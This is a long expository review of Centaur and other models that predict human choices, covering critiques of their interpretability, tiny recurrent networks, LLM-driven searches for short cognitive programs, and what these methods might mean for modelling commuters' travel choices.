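A log loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of 64 per cent for the option the person took, and 0.56 corresponds to 57 per cent. With new people, Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. In the planning game, players choose a vehicle that usually takes them to a particular place, then look for treasure there. The vehicles were spaceships in the training data and magic carpets in the new version. For the game with three machines, the specialised model used parameters fitted to a two-machine game and did only slightly better than random guessing, which would give a log loss of 1.10.

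The main comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameters for all participants, but psychologists typically fit such models to individuals, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur received the text of each person's session before each choice, so it could adjust to their habits.

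Binz and colleagues also report evidence beyond choices. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice was a better predictor of how long people took to make it than the specialised models' uncertainty was. The numbers inside Centaur were also better than those inside Llama at predicting brain scans of 94 people who played the treasure game.

The researchers describe Centaur as a foundation model of human cognition and say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory. They suggest that psychologists could use it to try out experiments before recruiting people, and they used it to improve a simpler model of product choice.

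Under Wang, Mo and Zhao's definition, Centaur would be more interpretable than nearly all the specialised models, because its lower log loss on the same choices indicates that its probabilities are closer to the true ones. But many cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur reveals anything about how people think.

### How much of the prediction is habit?

People often repeat their previous choice. Suppose someone playing two slot machines picks the same machine as last time on 80 per cent of trials. A model based only on this habit, with no information about the payouts, would have a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

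In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested whether Centaur depends on such patterns by separating information about the task from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when it received no task, but it did poorly on other tasks without the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from how each choice depends on the ones before it.

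Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. When they removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when the instructions were replaced with a false instruction to output the letter J whenever it saw the marker that comes before a choice. When they removed everything except the choices, it still beat them on two. Centaur's predictions were better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it did make some use of the text other than the choices.

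Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test with only the choices is good evidence that such cues are enough for Centaur to lead on two of the tasks. The other two tests are harder to interpret. Without the instructions, Centaur could have worked out the task from the descriptions of the trials. The false instruction is an odd test for a model that predicts people, because the people in the data never saw it and the text showed them making other choices. Someone predicting their next choice would also have learned to ignore the instruction. The result is more worrying for psychologists who want to test new instructions on Centaur, since they need its responses to change when the instructions do.

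A predictor can reasonably use people's habits, because habits are part of behaviour. But psychologists use bandit games to study how people learn from rewards. If a model can predict the choices well without using the rewards, its accuracy is poor evidence about how people learn from them.

Testing on new people would not expose such a shortcut, because their data contain the same patterns as the training data. In the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared Centaur to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said in the same article that four tasks were too few to refute the wider project, but thought Liu and Ding had "done enough to shift the burden of proof". Liu and Ding also picked the four tasks because Centaur did so well on them, so the tasks may be unusual.

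### Letting Centaur play

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was given the person's actual earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues argue that a model can predict well this way and still not behave like a person when it makes all the choices itself.

Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. One pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the other for the last 50. The player chooses the first machine for 55 rounds, then notices the change and switches for good. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulated player that follows this rule never switches, so the rule fails to reproduce the behaviour the experiment was designed to study.

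Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of this kind and added its choices to the text after each round. On average, Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama was worse at predicting the choices in their data, but its own play was closer to the expected switch. The choices in the data came from a simple learning model, so this test alone is weak evidence about people.

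The second test used human data from the "horizon task", a bandit game in which people know whether they have one free choice left or six. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the game itself, it did not explore more with six choices. In the third test, players had to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur, which had not trained on this task, predicted people's choices less well than the specialised model, and made many more errors than people when it played.

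Binz and colleagues had reported a better result for the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored a similar amount. Both reports may be accurate, because the two groups measured different things. A model can match people's average earnings without adjusting its play to the length of the game the way people do.

These failures also matter for choice modellers who care only about probabilities. If a model gave the true probability of every choice after every possible history, its own play would have the same statistical patterns as people's. A model that plays differently must have some of the probabilities wrong. The errors may occur after histories that people rarely produce, such as 20 losses in a row on the same machine, and so have little effect on its average score. Similarly, a network that predicts each day's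 commute from the previous ones might score well on real travel diaries but drift away from realistic behaviour when a planner uses it to simulate a whole year.

### Can a model without stated mechanisms be a theory?

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, accept that the collection of experiments is valuable. But they argue that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely enough, that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and that successful prediction is not the same as explanation. A *Science* news report, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), describes some of their tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could give a reaction time of one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same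 time but work very differently.

The memory test shows why a difference in mechanism can matter for prediction. Short-term memory limits how much of the past can influence a person's choice. Centaur can refer back to the whole text of a long session, so it may respond to events that a person would have forgotten.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur cannot lead to a theory of cognition because it doesn't propose any cognitive mechanisms. They describe it as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". In their view, a theory of the mind has to explain how parts such as memory and learning produce behaviour, which also rules some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could have learned to reproduce that pattern if the training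 data had contained it.

They also argue that if Centaur had predicted people's choices no better than chance, its failure would not have refuted any particular idea about the mind. The fault could have been in the training data, the training method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights. This is why they borrow the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong" for their title.

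This argument is stronger against the method than against the finished model. The trained Centaur makes definite predictions, and Namazova and colleagues found that some were false. There are also limits to what it imitates. When Binz and colleagues had it take the role of people guessing their opponents' moves in economic games, it guessed the moves of humans better (64 per cent correct) than those of an artificial agent (35 per cent), as the people in the original study had. But Orr and colleagues are right that neither its successes nor its failures point to a particular mechanism.

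Binz and colleagues hope to study the numbers inside Centaur and use what they learn to form hypotheses about how people make choices. That may be difficult, because Méloux and colleagues found many conflicting explanations for much smaller networks. Even a correct account of Centaur's steps would need testing on people.

The brain scans do not establish whether Centaur makes choices the way people do. Orr and colleagues point out that the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each person and brain region to link Centaur's internal activity to the scans. In their view, the result shows only that this activity contains slightly more useful information than Llama's. The brain and Centaur both have to keep track of the same task, so their activity could be correlated even if they do the task differently.

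Orr and colleagues also criticise Binz and colleagues for leaving out cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which are computer models that spell out steps of thought and apply them to many tasks. The comparison also lacked data on the process of choosing, such as eye movements or what people say as they think aloud. Centaur reads a text version of each experiment, while the participants in many of the originals saw images and had to respond quickly. Nobody had given people the text version to check that they would behave the same way.

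Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy". A researcher commits it by concluding that a machine has the same ability as a person, with the same explanation, because their outputs are the same. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, for example, but an account of how a jet engine works does not explain how a bird stays up.

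Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur on the treasure game by listing what the standard theory says people need to play it. Players must learn gradually from each reward and plan by working out where each first choice is likely to lead. They also need a working memory that holds information during a round but has room for only a few items. Centaur met just one of these requirements, holding information, which carried a sixth of the total weight. The score's validity depends on the list, which assumes that the standard theory is true of people and doesn't count Centaur's adjustments to a growing record of play as learning, because the model's weights stay fixed.

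Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five other language models information about the game's rewards and asked them to predict 300 human choices. These models had not been trained on the psychology data, yet their log loss was comparable to Centaur's. The comparison is rough because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated each probability by asking the same question 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read the probabilities directly from Centaur. The result suggests that predicting people well in this game may not require training on millions of human choices. It is weaker evidence that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, because all six systems are language models.

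### A more modest role for Centaur

The Centaur team did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study, but six of its members discuss the general problem in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026). They accept that models like Centaur may use shortcuts, and that realistic behaviour produced for the wrong reasons can create "an illusion of mechanistic clarity". They recommend using such models to generate hypotheses faster and checking the results against data from people. They note that different programs can behave identically, and suggest that brain recordings could help researchers choose between them. This view is much closer to the critics' position than the idea that a predictive model only needs to be translated into a theory.

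Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, then tested whether theories developed on Centaur also apply to people. Three of the researchers had worked on Centaur, and one had worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. Their automated system began with take-the-best and tallying, a rule that counts the attributes on which each product is better. Language models designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, Centaur answered in place of people, and the system rewrote whichever theory did worse. It repeated this process 25 times.

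The researchers compared the final theories with ten experiments on real people. For each pair of products, they squared the difference between the share of people who chose one product and the share that the theory predicted. This comes close to estimating interpretation loss directly, which is possible here because many people answered the same questions. The average squared difference was 0.021 for the best new theory, 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying, which correspond to typical errors of about 14, 33 and 40 percentage points.

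In the best new theory, people check attributes in order of reliability and stop if one difference is large enough relative to the others. Otherwise, they weigh all the attributes. The same system had developed other theories using real people, and the best of these had an average error of 0.018, though it had an advantage because it came from the same ten experiments.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that the method can work even if Centaur gets some behaviour wrong, as long as it correctly predicts the behaviour that separates the competing theories. They acknowledge that the method could still produce "theories of Centaur rather than people", and recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments are unlike Centaur's training data.

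The original theories were weak baselines because both ignore how large a difference is, and the researchers drew their parameters at random from wide ranges instead of fitting them to people. The new theory states a series of steps, which answers one of Orr and colleagues' complaints. But the researchers tested it only on choices, and a different procedure could produce the same shares of choices, so they have not shown that people follow those steps.

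### Predicting, giving reasons and explaining

Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that researchers often conflate when they use language models to study decisions. A model predicts a decision if it gets new choices right. It provides a rationale if it gives a reason that people find coherent and plausible. It explains the decision only if there is evidence that its account reflects what produced or shaped the choice. Centaur's results on choices support the first claim.

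A system can meet the first two standards and fail the third. It could predict from a commuter's habits that she will drive, then write that she values comfort. The prediction might be right and the reason sensible, even if she drives only because the bus stop has closed. Even a reason that accurately describes the system's computation could be wrong about the commuter.

People's own explanations have the same weakness. Wang cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice, and participants gave convincing reasons for a choice they had not made. Wang argues that checking a language model's explanations does not hold it to a higher standard than people, because psychologists also treat people's reports as data that need checking.

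Wang argues that researchers who claim an explanation should say exactly what they are explaining, such as a preference, a rule or what people pay attention to. They should also show that their evidence fits their explanation better than a weaker rival, such as a model that predicts the choice and then makes up a reason. They should use evidence that suits the claim and limit their conclusion to the task and the kind of people in the study.

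Wang applies this to risky choices. Suppose people turn down a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100 (the numbers are invented). A language model may predict this and generate the explanation that people dislike losses. But they might dislike risk of any kind. Researchers could test which explanation is right by offering a similar group a choice between £100 for certain and a coin toss for £210 or nothing. The toss is still £110 better or £100 worse than the safe option, but nobody can end up with less than they started with. More people should accept this toss if they dislike losses in particular, while the change should make little difference if they dislike risk in general.

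Eye movements, or the order in which people look up information, would be more useful for testing a claim about attention. Researchers can also check whether their method finds the right answer for artificial agents whose mechanism they know. When they have only records of past behaviour, they may be able to use a natural experiment, such as a rule change that affected some people and not others. Wang thinks that otherwise they will often have to present their account as a hypothesis.

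Some researchers would reply that prediction is worthwhile even if nobody knows the mechanism. Wang agrees, and objects only to calling prediction an explanation. The proposal sets no numerical threshold because the right test depends on the claim, so researchers could still disagree about whether a study has done enough.

### What "mechanism" means for commuters

By Wang's standard, a low interpretation loss is evidence of good prediction, not of how commuters decide. Wang, Mo and Zhao do call the true choice probabilities a "mechanism", but they could fairly reply that they define the word by those probabilities and make no claim about mental steps. A planner who knew the right probability at every fare would not need to know those steps.

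In practice, a network learns from a limited range of prices, and the steps people use to decide can matter outside that range. Suppose parking in a city has always cost between £2 and £8 a day. Some commuters drive whenever it costs less than £10 and never consider the bus. Others compare the cost with the time they would lose on a slow bus, and also drive. A network could predict both groups' choices perfectly. If the city raised the charge to £12, the first group would stop driving but many of the second might continue, and a planner could not tell from the old choices how large each group was.

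The steps people follow to decide can matter even when prices and travel times stay the same. If a journey-planning app started listing each option's price before its travel time, commuters who decide on the first large difference they see might switch to a cheaper option, while those who weigh everything would choose as before. A model with only price and time as inputs would predict no change for either group.

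To test whether commuters check attributes in order, a researcher could use an app to offer them trips for which checking in order and weighing every attribute lead to different choices. The app could record which details they open and in what order, and show the price first to a random half of users. If the results fitted the checking rule and not its rivals, they would be evidence of a mechanism in the psychologist's sense, at least for people who use the app.

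## Can one model be both simple and true to behaviour?

In many comparisons so far, the model that best matched people's choices was too large to read, and the readable model missed part of the behaviour. Some researchers expect this trade-off to hold in general. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that models of neural systems are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". On this view, complicated behaviour needs a complicated model, whose equations would be hard to grasp even when written out.

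The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite view in a 2019 article about high-stakes decisions. She argued that when the inputs are meaningful, as in a criminal record, simple models can often predict about as well as complex ones. Many models may fit such data almost equally well, and one of them may be short enough to read.

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner quote Chirimuuta and take a position between the two. They accept that accuracy may make a single model harder to understand, but deny that it reduces scientists' understanding of the brain. In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two predictors, which he can do perfectly in his head, but it predicts poorly. Alice's model weights five predictors separately. She sometimes mixes up the weights and always forgets the fifth predictor, but she still predicts the behaviour better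 than Bob.

The example shows that a half-understood model can be more useful than a fully understood one. But Alice can keep most of her model in her head, which nobody could do with 50,000 weights. Crook and Kästner accept that whether scientists learn more from complex models is an empirical question.

### Networks with one to four units

A recurrent network reads a sequence of events and carries a few numbers forward from each event to the next. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted very small recurrent networks to the choices of individual animals and people. After each choice, the network received the choice and its result, updated its numbers and gave a probability for each option in the next choice.

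The researchers used eight data sets from six tasks. In reversal learning, one option is rewarded more often than the others, and the best option occasionally changes without warning. In a two-stage task, the first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and the reward depends on the place.

| Task | Subjects | Size of network that predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning, two options | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 2 units |
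| Two-stage task | 4 rats, 10 mice | 2 units |
| Two-stage task in which the usual destinations also swap | 17 mice | 4 units |
| Reversal learning, three options | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Four options with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Two-stage task with choices at both stages | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 units |

For the animals, Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 existing models. Some of these raise or lower an option's value after each reward, some also use knowledge of where each choice leads, and others calculate the probability that each option is currently the best. In every animal data set, a tiny network predicted new choices better than all the existing models. Larger networks did no better, so a model of these animals could have very few units without losing accuracy. For people, the researchers compared the networks with more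 than ten existing models, and networks with two to four units beat those that carried forward the same number of quantities. The gains over existing models were sometimes small.

"Tiny" refers to how many numbers the network carries from one choice to the next. A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the existing models have two to ten. The extra parameters let the network respond to rewards in ways nobody specified in advance.

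### Reading a network from a plot

A network with one unit has a single running number, which is equivalent to the subject's current preference between two options. Ji-An and colleagues express it as the log odds, L = ln(P₁/P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of choosing each option. L is 0 when the subject is indifferent and 1 when the probability of choosing option 1 is 0.73. They plot the change in L after a trial against L before it, using four curves, one for each combination of choice (option 1 or 2) and outcome (reward or no reward).

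The simplest of the older models shows how to read such a plot. It raises the value of an option by a fixed fraction α of the gap between the reward and the current value, and makes the other option's value the exact opposite. After some algebra, the changes in L are

- α(m − L) after a reward for option 1,
- −α(m + L) after a reward for option 2,
- −αL after no reward, whichever option the animal chose,

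where m is the strongest preference that the model can reach. These are parallel straight lines, and the preference settles where a line crosses zero. Repeated rewards for option 1 take L towards m, and repeated failures take it towards indifference.

Suppose α is 0.4, m is 3 and L is 1. A reward for option 1 adds 0.8 to L, which raises the probability of choosing that option from 0.73 to 0.86. A reward for option 2 instead subtracts 1.6 from L, which lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.35. The reward for option 2 has the larger effect because it is further from what the model predicted.

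The plot for one monkey's network looked broadly like this, with failures moving the network towards indifference. It looked less like the plot for the model that calculates probabilities, in which a failure on one option has the same effect as a reward on the other. But the network's lines curved, so the monkey's learning rate seemed to depend on its current preference. The two curves for unrewarded choices also separated at extreme preferences, which suggests that the monkey's tendency to repeat its choices varied with its preference. None of the older models in the comparison had these features.

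For a network with two units, the researchers draw a map of arrows for each outcome instead of a single curve. In one monkey's network, the value of an option that had just failed moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Suppose the two values are 0.8 and 0.2, and each failure of the first option moves its value halfway to the target. Under the usual rule, repeated failures take that value to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1, so the monkey comes to prefer the other option. Under the new rule, the value goes to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275 and never falls below 0.2, so failures alone can make the monkey indifferent but cannot make it prefer the other option.

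Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an older model, which then predicted almost as well as the two-unit network. The revised model is a short set of equations that a person can read, and the researchers used the network mainly to find what the older model lacked.

The plots for rats in the two-stage task also showed that a reward after an unusual transition left some rats close to indifferent between the two first choices, instead of strengthening their preference for either. The effect was weaker in mice doing the harder version of the task. Animals that showed the effect more strongly also tended to do better at the task (a correlation of 0.62).

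### Simulated animals and scarce data

A network could fit an animal's choices well but have misleading curves, as in the travel networks with implausible elasticities. To check for this, Ji-An and colleagues simulated animals that followed known learning rules and fitted networks to their choices. The networks predicted the choices as well as the rules that had generated them, and the best network had the same number of running quantities as the true rule. This is good evidence that the method can recover strategies of these kinds, but weaker evidence that it can recover a real animal's strategy if that strategy has some other form.

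The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 trials from a subject to outperform the older models, an amount that is common for animals but rare for people. To reduce this, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects, then a tiny "student" for each subject to match the teacher's probabilities. A probability of 0.7 contains more information than a single choice, which could have come from a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. For one representative mouse, a student needed 350 trials to beat the best older model, compared with 3,000 without a teacher. However, the student also copies the teacher's mistakes about that mouse.

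### Is a tiny network simulatable?

In the one-unit networks that Ji-An and colleagues used for animals, each combination of choice and outcome has its own nine parameters. Updating the network and calculating the next choice takes about eight multiplications and a few exponentials. At ten seconds each, the multiplications take about 80 seconds for one choice, or more than three hours for a session of 150 choices. The network therefore passes Lipton's test for a single prediction if the person already knows its current state.

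The plot is much quicker to use. Someone can find the current preference on the horizontal axis, read the change from the relevant curve and add it. For a network with one unit, the only loss is in the precision of the drawing, because the preference fully determines the network's state. The plot also shows how the network would respond from every other state. The individual weights still have no obvious meaning, so the network is less decomposable than a short equation, but the one number it updates, the preference, has a clear meaning.

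This advantage fades as networks grow. With two units, a reader needs a map for every outcome. With more than two, the researchers summarise the changes with linear equations that only approximate the network. The networks that best predicted people had 5 to 20 units, so readers must rely on these approximations. The researchers did not test whether readers could predict a network's behaviour from its plot. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people who worked through small networks by hand did little better than guessing.

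### Using a large model to find a small one

A large predictor can also help researchers improve a short model. Binz and colleagues showed this with Centaur, using people's choices between two products that four experts had rated good or bad. They first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

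The researchers turned this simple strategy into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted well and the strategy had not. Without a better predictor, an analyst can't easily tell whether a missed choice is noise or part of a pattern. In the ten cases with the largest difference, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting good ratings and take-the-best, which follows the most reliable expert whose ratings of the products differ. The new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and a person can work out its predictions on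 paper.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. But their final model also adds up weighted ratings. If σ is the share given to take-the-best, the weights on the four experts are

1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ.

The earlier weighted model had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while the new one lets σ differ between people. For example, one good rating from the first expert outweighs good ratings from the second and third together when σ is 0.9, but not when it is 0.5. The better fit is evidence that people weight the experts differently from the original formula, but not that they switch between two rules.

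Researchers have since tried to use what happens inside a language model as well as its predictions. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), an AI agent examines a model's internal activity while the model simulates people's behaviour, and proposes mechanisms to add to a classical theory. Another agent then writes each proposal as code that researchers can test against data.

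### Searching for short programs

Other researchers skip the large predictor and have a language model write candidate theories as computer programs. They score each program by how well it predicts real choices, have the language model modify the best ones, and repeat the process. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* and found programs that predicted reward learning in three species better than the best existing models.

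The follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), measured how much accuracy the researchers lost by choosing simpler programs, using five data sets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. They first searched for the program that fitted best, regardless of length. On average, it was about as accurate as large recurrent networks, though it was 0.9 percentage points worse on the human data. They then searched for the simplest program that kept a set share of the best-fitting program's advantage over the best handmade model.

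| Minimum share of the advantage kept | Complexity, compared with the best-fitting program | What the researchers could understand |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | Too long and repetitive to follow easily |
| 90% | 30% | Often not the whole program |
| 75% | 14% | The whole program, with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | The whole program, readily |

The trade-off between simplicity and predictive accuracy is far from even. Giving up a tenth of their predictive advantage over the handmade models made the programs about 70 per cent less complex. The simplest programs were on average less complex than the handmade models, and 54 of the 58 programs predicted significantly better than those models. The advantage varied a lot. The best-fitting programs raised the typical probability given to the subject's actual choice by 5.8 percentage points on the human data, but by only about half a point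 for rats, flies and monkeys choosing between options.

Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by "Halstead effort", which depends on how many different operations and variables a program contains and how often it repeats them. If only assignment and arithmetic signs count as operations, the learning rule q = q + a × (r − q) scores about 84, and the rule q = r, which replaces the old value with the latest reward, scores about 2. Giving "q" a more helpful name would not change the score. The researchers judged readability themselves and did not base those judgements on a test of other readers.

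Reading the programs led to a prediction that the researchers could check. In the human task, people chose repeatedly between four keys and received 1 to 100 points. A simplified program replaced the value of the chosen key with the latest reward, and moved the values of the other keys towards the recent average. If someone presses the same key twice and gets 80 points, then 50, the key's value is now 50, and the earlier 80 no longer counts in its favour. But the 80 did raise the average, which raises the values of the other keys. The program therefore predicts that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encourage them to switch. A standard learning model predicts that both encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found the pattern that the program implied.

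They warn that such a program may not match the process in the brain, and they treat it as a hypothesis. Still, a person found the prediction by reading the model, which would have been much harder with a large network.

### Programs that cheat

A short program can have an excellent score and still be worthless, for example if it uses the choice it is supposed to predict. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) examined this problem in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, using tests of planning, learning and memory. They automatically rejected any program that used that choice, used later results or gave different answers to the same input. They also simplified programs that had redundant parameters.

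In one version of the planning search, the programs scored an average of 221 on a measure similar to AIC, where lower is better. Without either safeguard, the average improved to 158. But up to 18 per cent of the programs accepted in that search gave inconsistent answers, and 2.5 per cent used the choice they were predicting. Kwon and colleagues suspect these faults made the scores look better than they should. Because the code is readable, a careful person can at least find the line that uses the choice being predicted.

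Their results on learning show how two readable models can explain the same people's behaviour differently. In the standard model, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad results. In the program they found, good and bad results share one learning rate, and people differ in how fast they forget the options they haven't chosen. The program predicted behaviour better. It also implies that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they will be to return to it, which a psychologist could test in a new experiment.

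A related method searches for equations instead of programs. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* fits recurrent networks to behaviour and searches for short equations that describe them, and *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* applies equation discovery to reward learning. Jagadish and colleagues note in *Toward an automated science of the mind* that language models can write almost any kind of theory but inherit biases from their training data. Equation search relies more on the behavioural data, but can express fewer theories.

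Both methods usually use only people's choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, also gave the search a record of what people said while they chose between risky options. The resulting models predicted new choices better. For 69.4 per cent of participants, the search also found a different type of model, generally shifting from comparing the options explicitly towards giving each one an overall utility. People may not describe accurately how they choose, but the result suggests that a short model found from choices alone can easily have the wrong structure.

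### Training a network to resemble a tree

An older approach keeps the large network but trains it to behave in a way that a small model can copy. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) did this in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, using Lipton's definition of simulatability. During training, they fitted a decision tree to the network's own predictions and counted the average number of questions the tree needed for one case. They then trained the network to minimise

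prediction error + λ × average number of questions,

where a larger λ puts more weight on simplicity. If half the cases need two questions and half need four, the average is three. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the size of the tree because a tree may need many branches for a few unusual cases while most cases remain easy.

Training makes small changes to the weights by following the slope of the error, but the number of questions in a tree has no usable slope. The researchers solved this by training a second, small network to estimate that number from the first network's weights.

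In a test with artificial sequences, the tree recovered the rule that had generated the labels. The researchers also report that, on sepsis and HIV data, the method made networks easier to simulate without reducing their accuracy, and that ordinary decision trees were noticeably less accurate than these networks. When one small tree could not imitate the whole network, they used separate trees for groups that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients.

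Someone who uses the tree is simulating the tree, not the network. If the two disagree about 5 per cent of patients, a doctor can't tell from the tree alone which patients those are. The penalty also makes the network simple without making it true to whatever produced the data. More recent methods apply the demand for simplicity to the final model itself, as Kasenberg and colleagues did with their programs, so people read the same model that makes the predictions.

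### From the laboratory to commuters

Most of these successes come from tasks with repeated choices between two to four options, which helps to explain why the models can be so small. The monkey's plot needs only four curves because there are only four combinations of choice and outcome. A similar plot for a commuter described by 25 inputs, each with two levels, would need more than 33 million curves. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not scale easily to more complex tasks.

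Getting enough data from each person is also a problem. Someone who makes two commuting trips a day, 225 days a year, would take more than six years to provide 3,000 choices and about nine months to provide 350. Fares, jobs and homes could change in that time. Travel surveys often ask each person only a few questions, so researchers would have to pool data from many people and accept a less individual model.

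Lucas described a further difficulty with markets, which is that people respond to what they expect others and the government to do. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest their method could work in economics, where data are plentiful and important causes are hidden. They have not tried it there, and a short program found under one policy might fail under another, just as a network would.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on a more open-ended task. People saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers had a language model edit a correct program to try to reproduce each wrong answer. It succeeded for 49 per cent of the wrong answers they considered, usually by changing only a few lines.

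They typically found two different programs for each distinct wrong answer, and they say a program does not describe how the person arrived at the rule. Each program also had to match only one answer, and matching a known answer is much weaker evidence than predicting a new one. In about 77 per cent of the cases they could reproduce, the programs failed on every example the person had seen, so those people may have applied a better rule carelessly instead of believing the rule in the program.

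Language is even harder because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible words and word parts at every step, and its choice may depend on anything earlier in the text. None of these studies found a short model that predicts ordinary language as well as a large network does.

For travel, the method that Binz and colleagues used with Centaur seems the most promising, because the large predictor can learn from many people at once. In the earlier cycling example, a good network would give a probability of 0.8 for cycling a medium distance, while the logit with one weight on distance gives 0.4. If an analyst ranked the survey answers by how much better the network predicted them than the logit did, the answers from people who cycled a medium distance would come first. The analyst could then add a rule for medium trips to get a model that is both readable and accurate.

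This works only if the network is closer to the truth than the model it is meant to improve. In the Singapore survey, the ordinary network had a worse log loss than the logit, so a similar list would have included many cases where the network was overconfident and right only by chance. An analyst should first compare the two models on held-out choices, then test any new rule on people whose answers were not used to find it.
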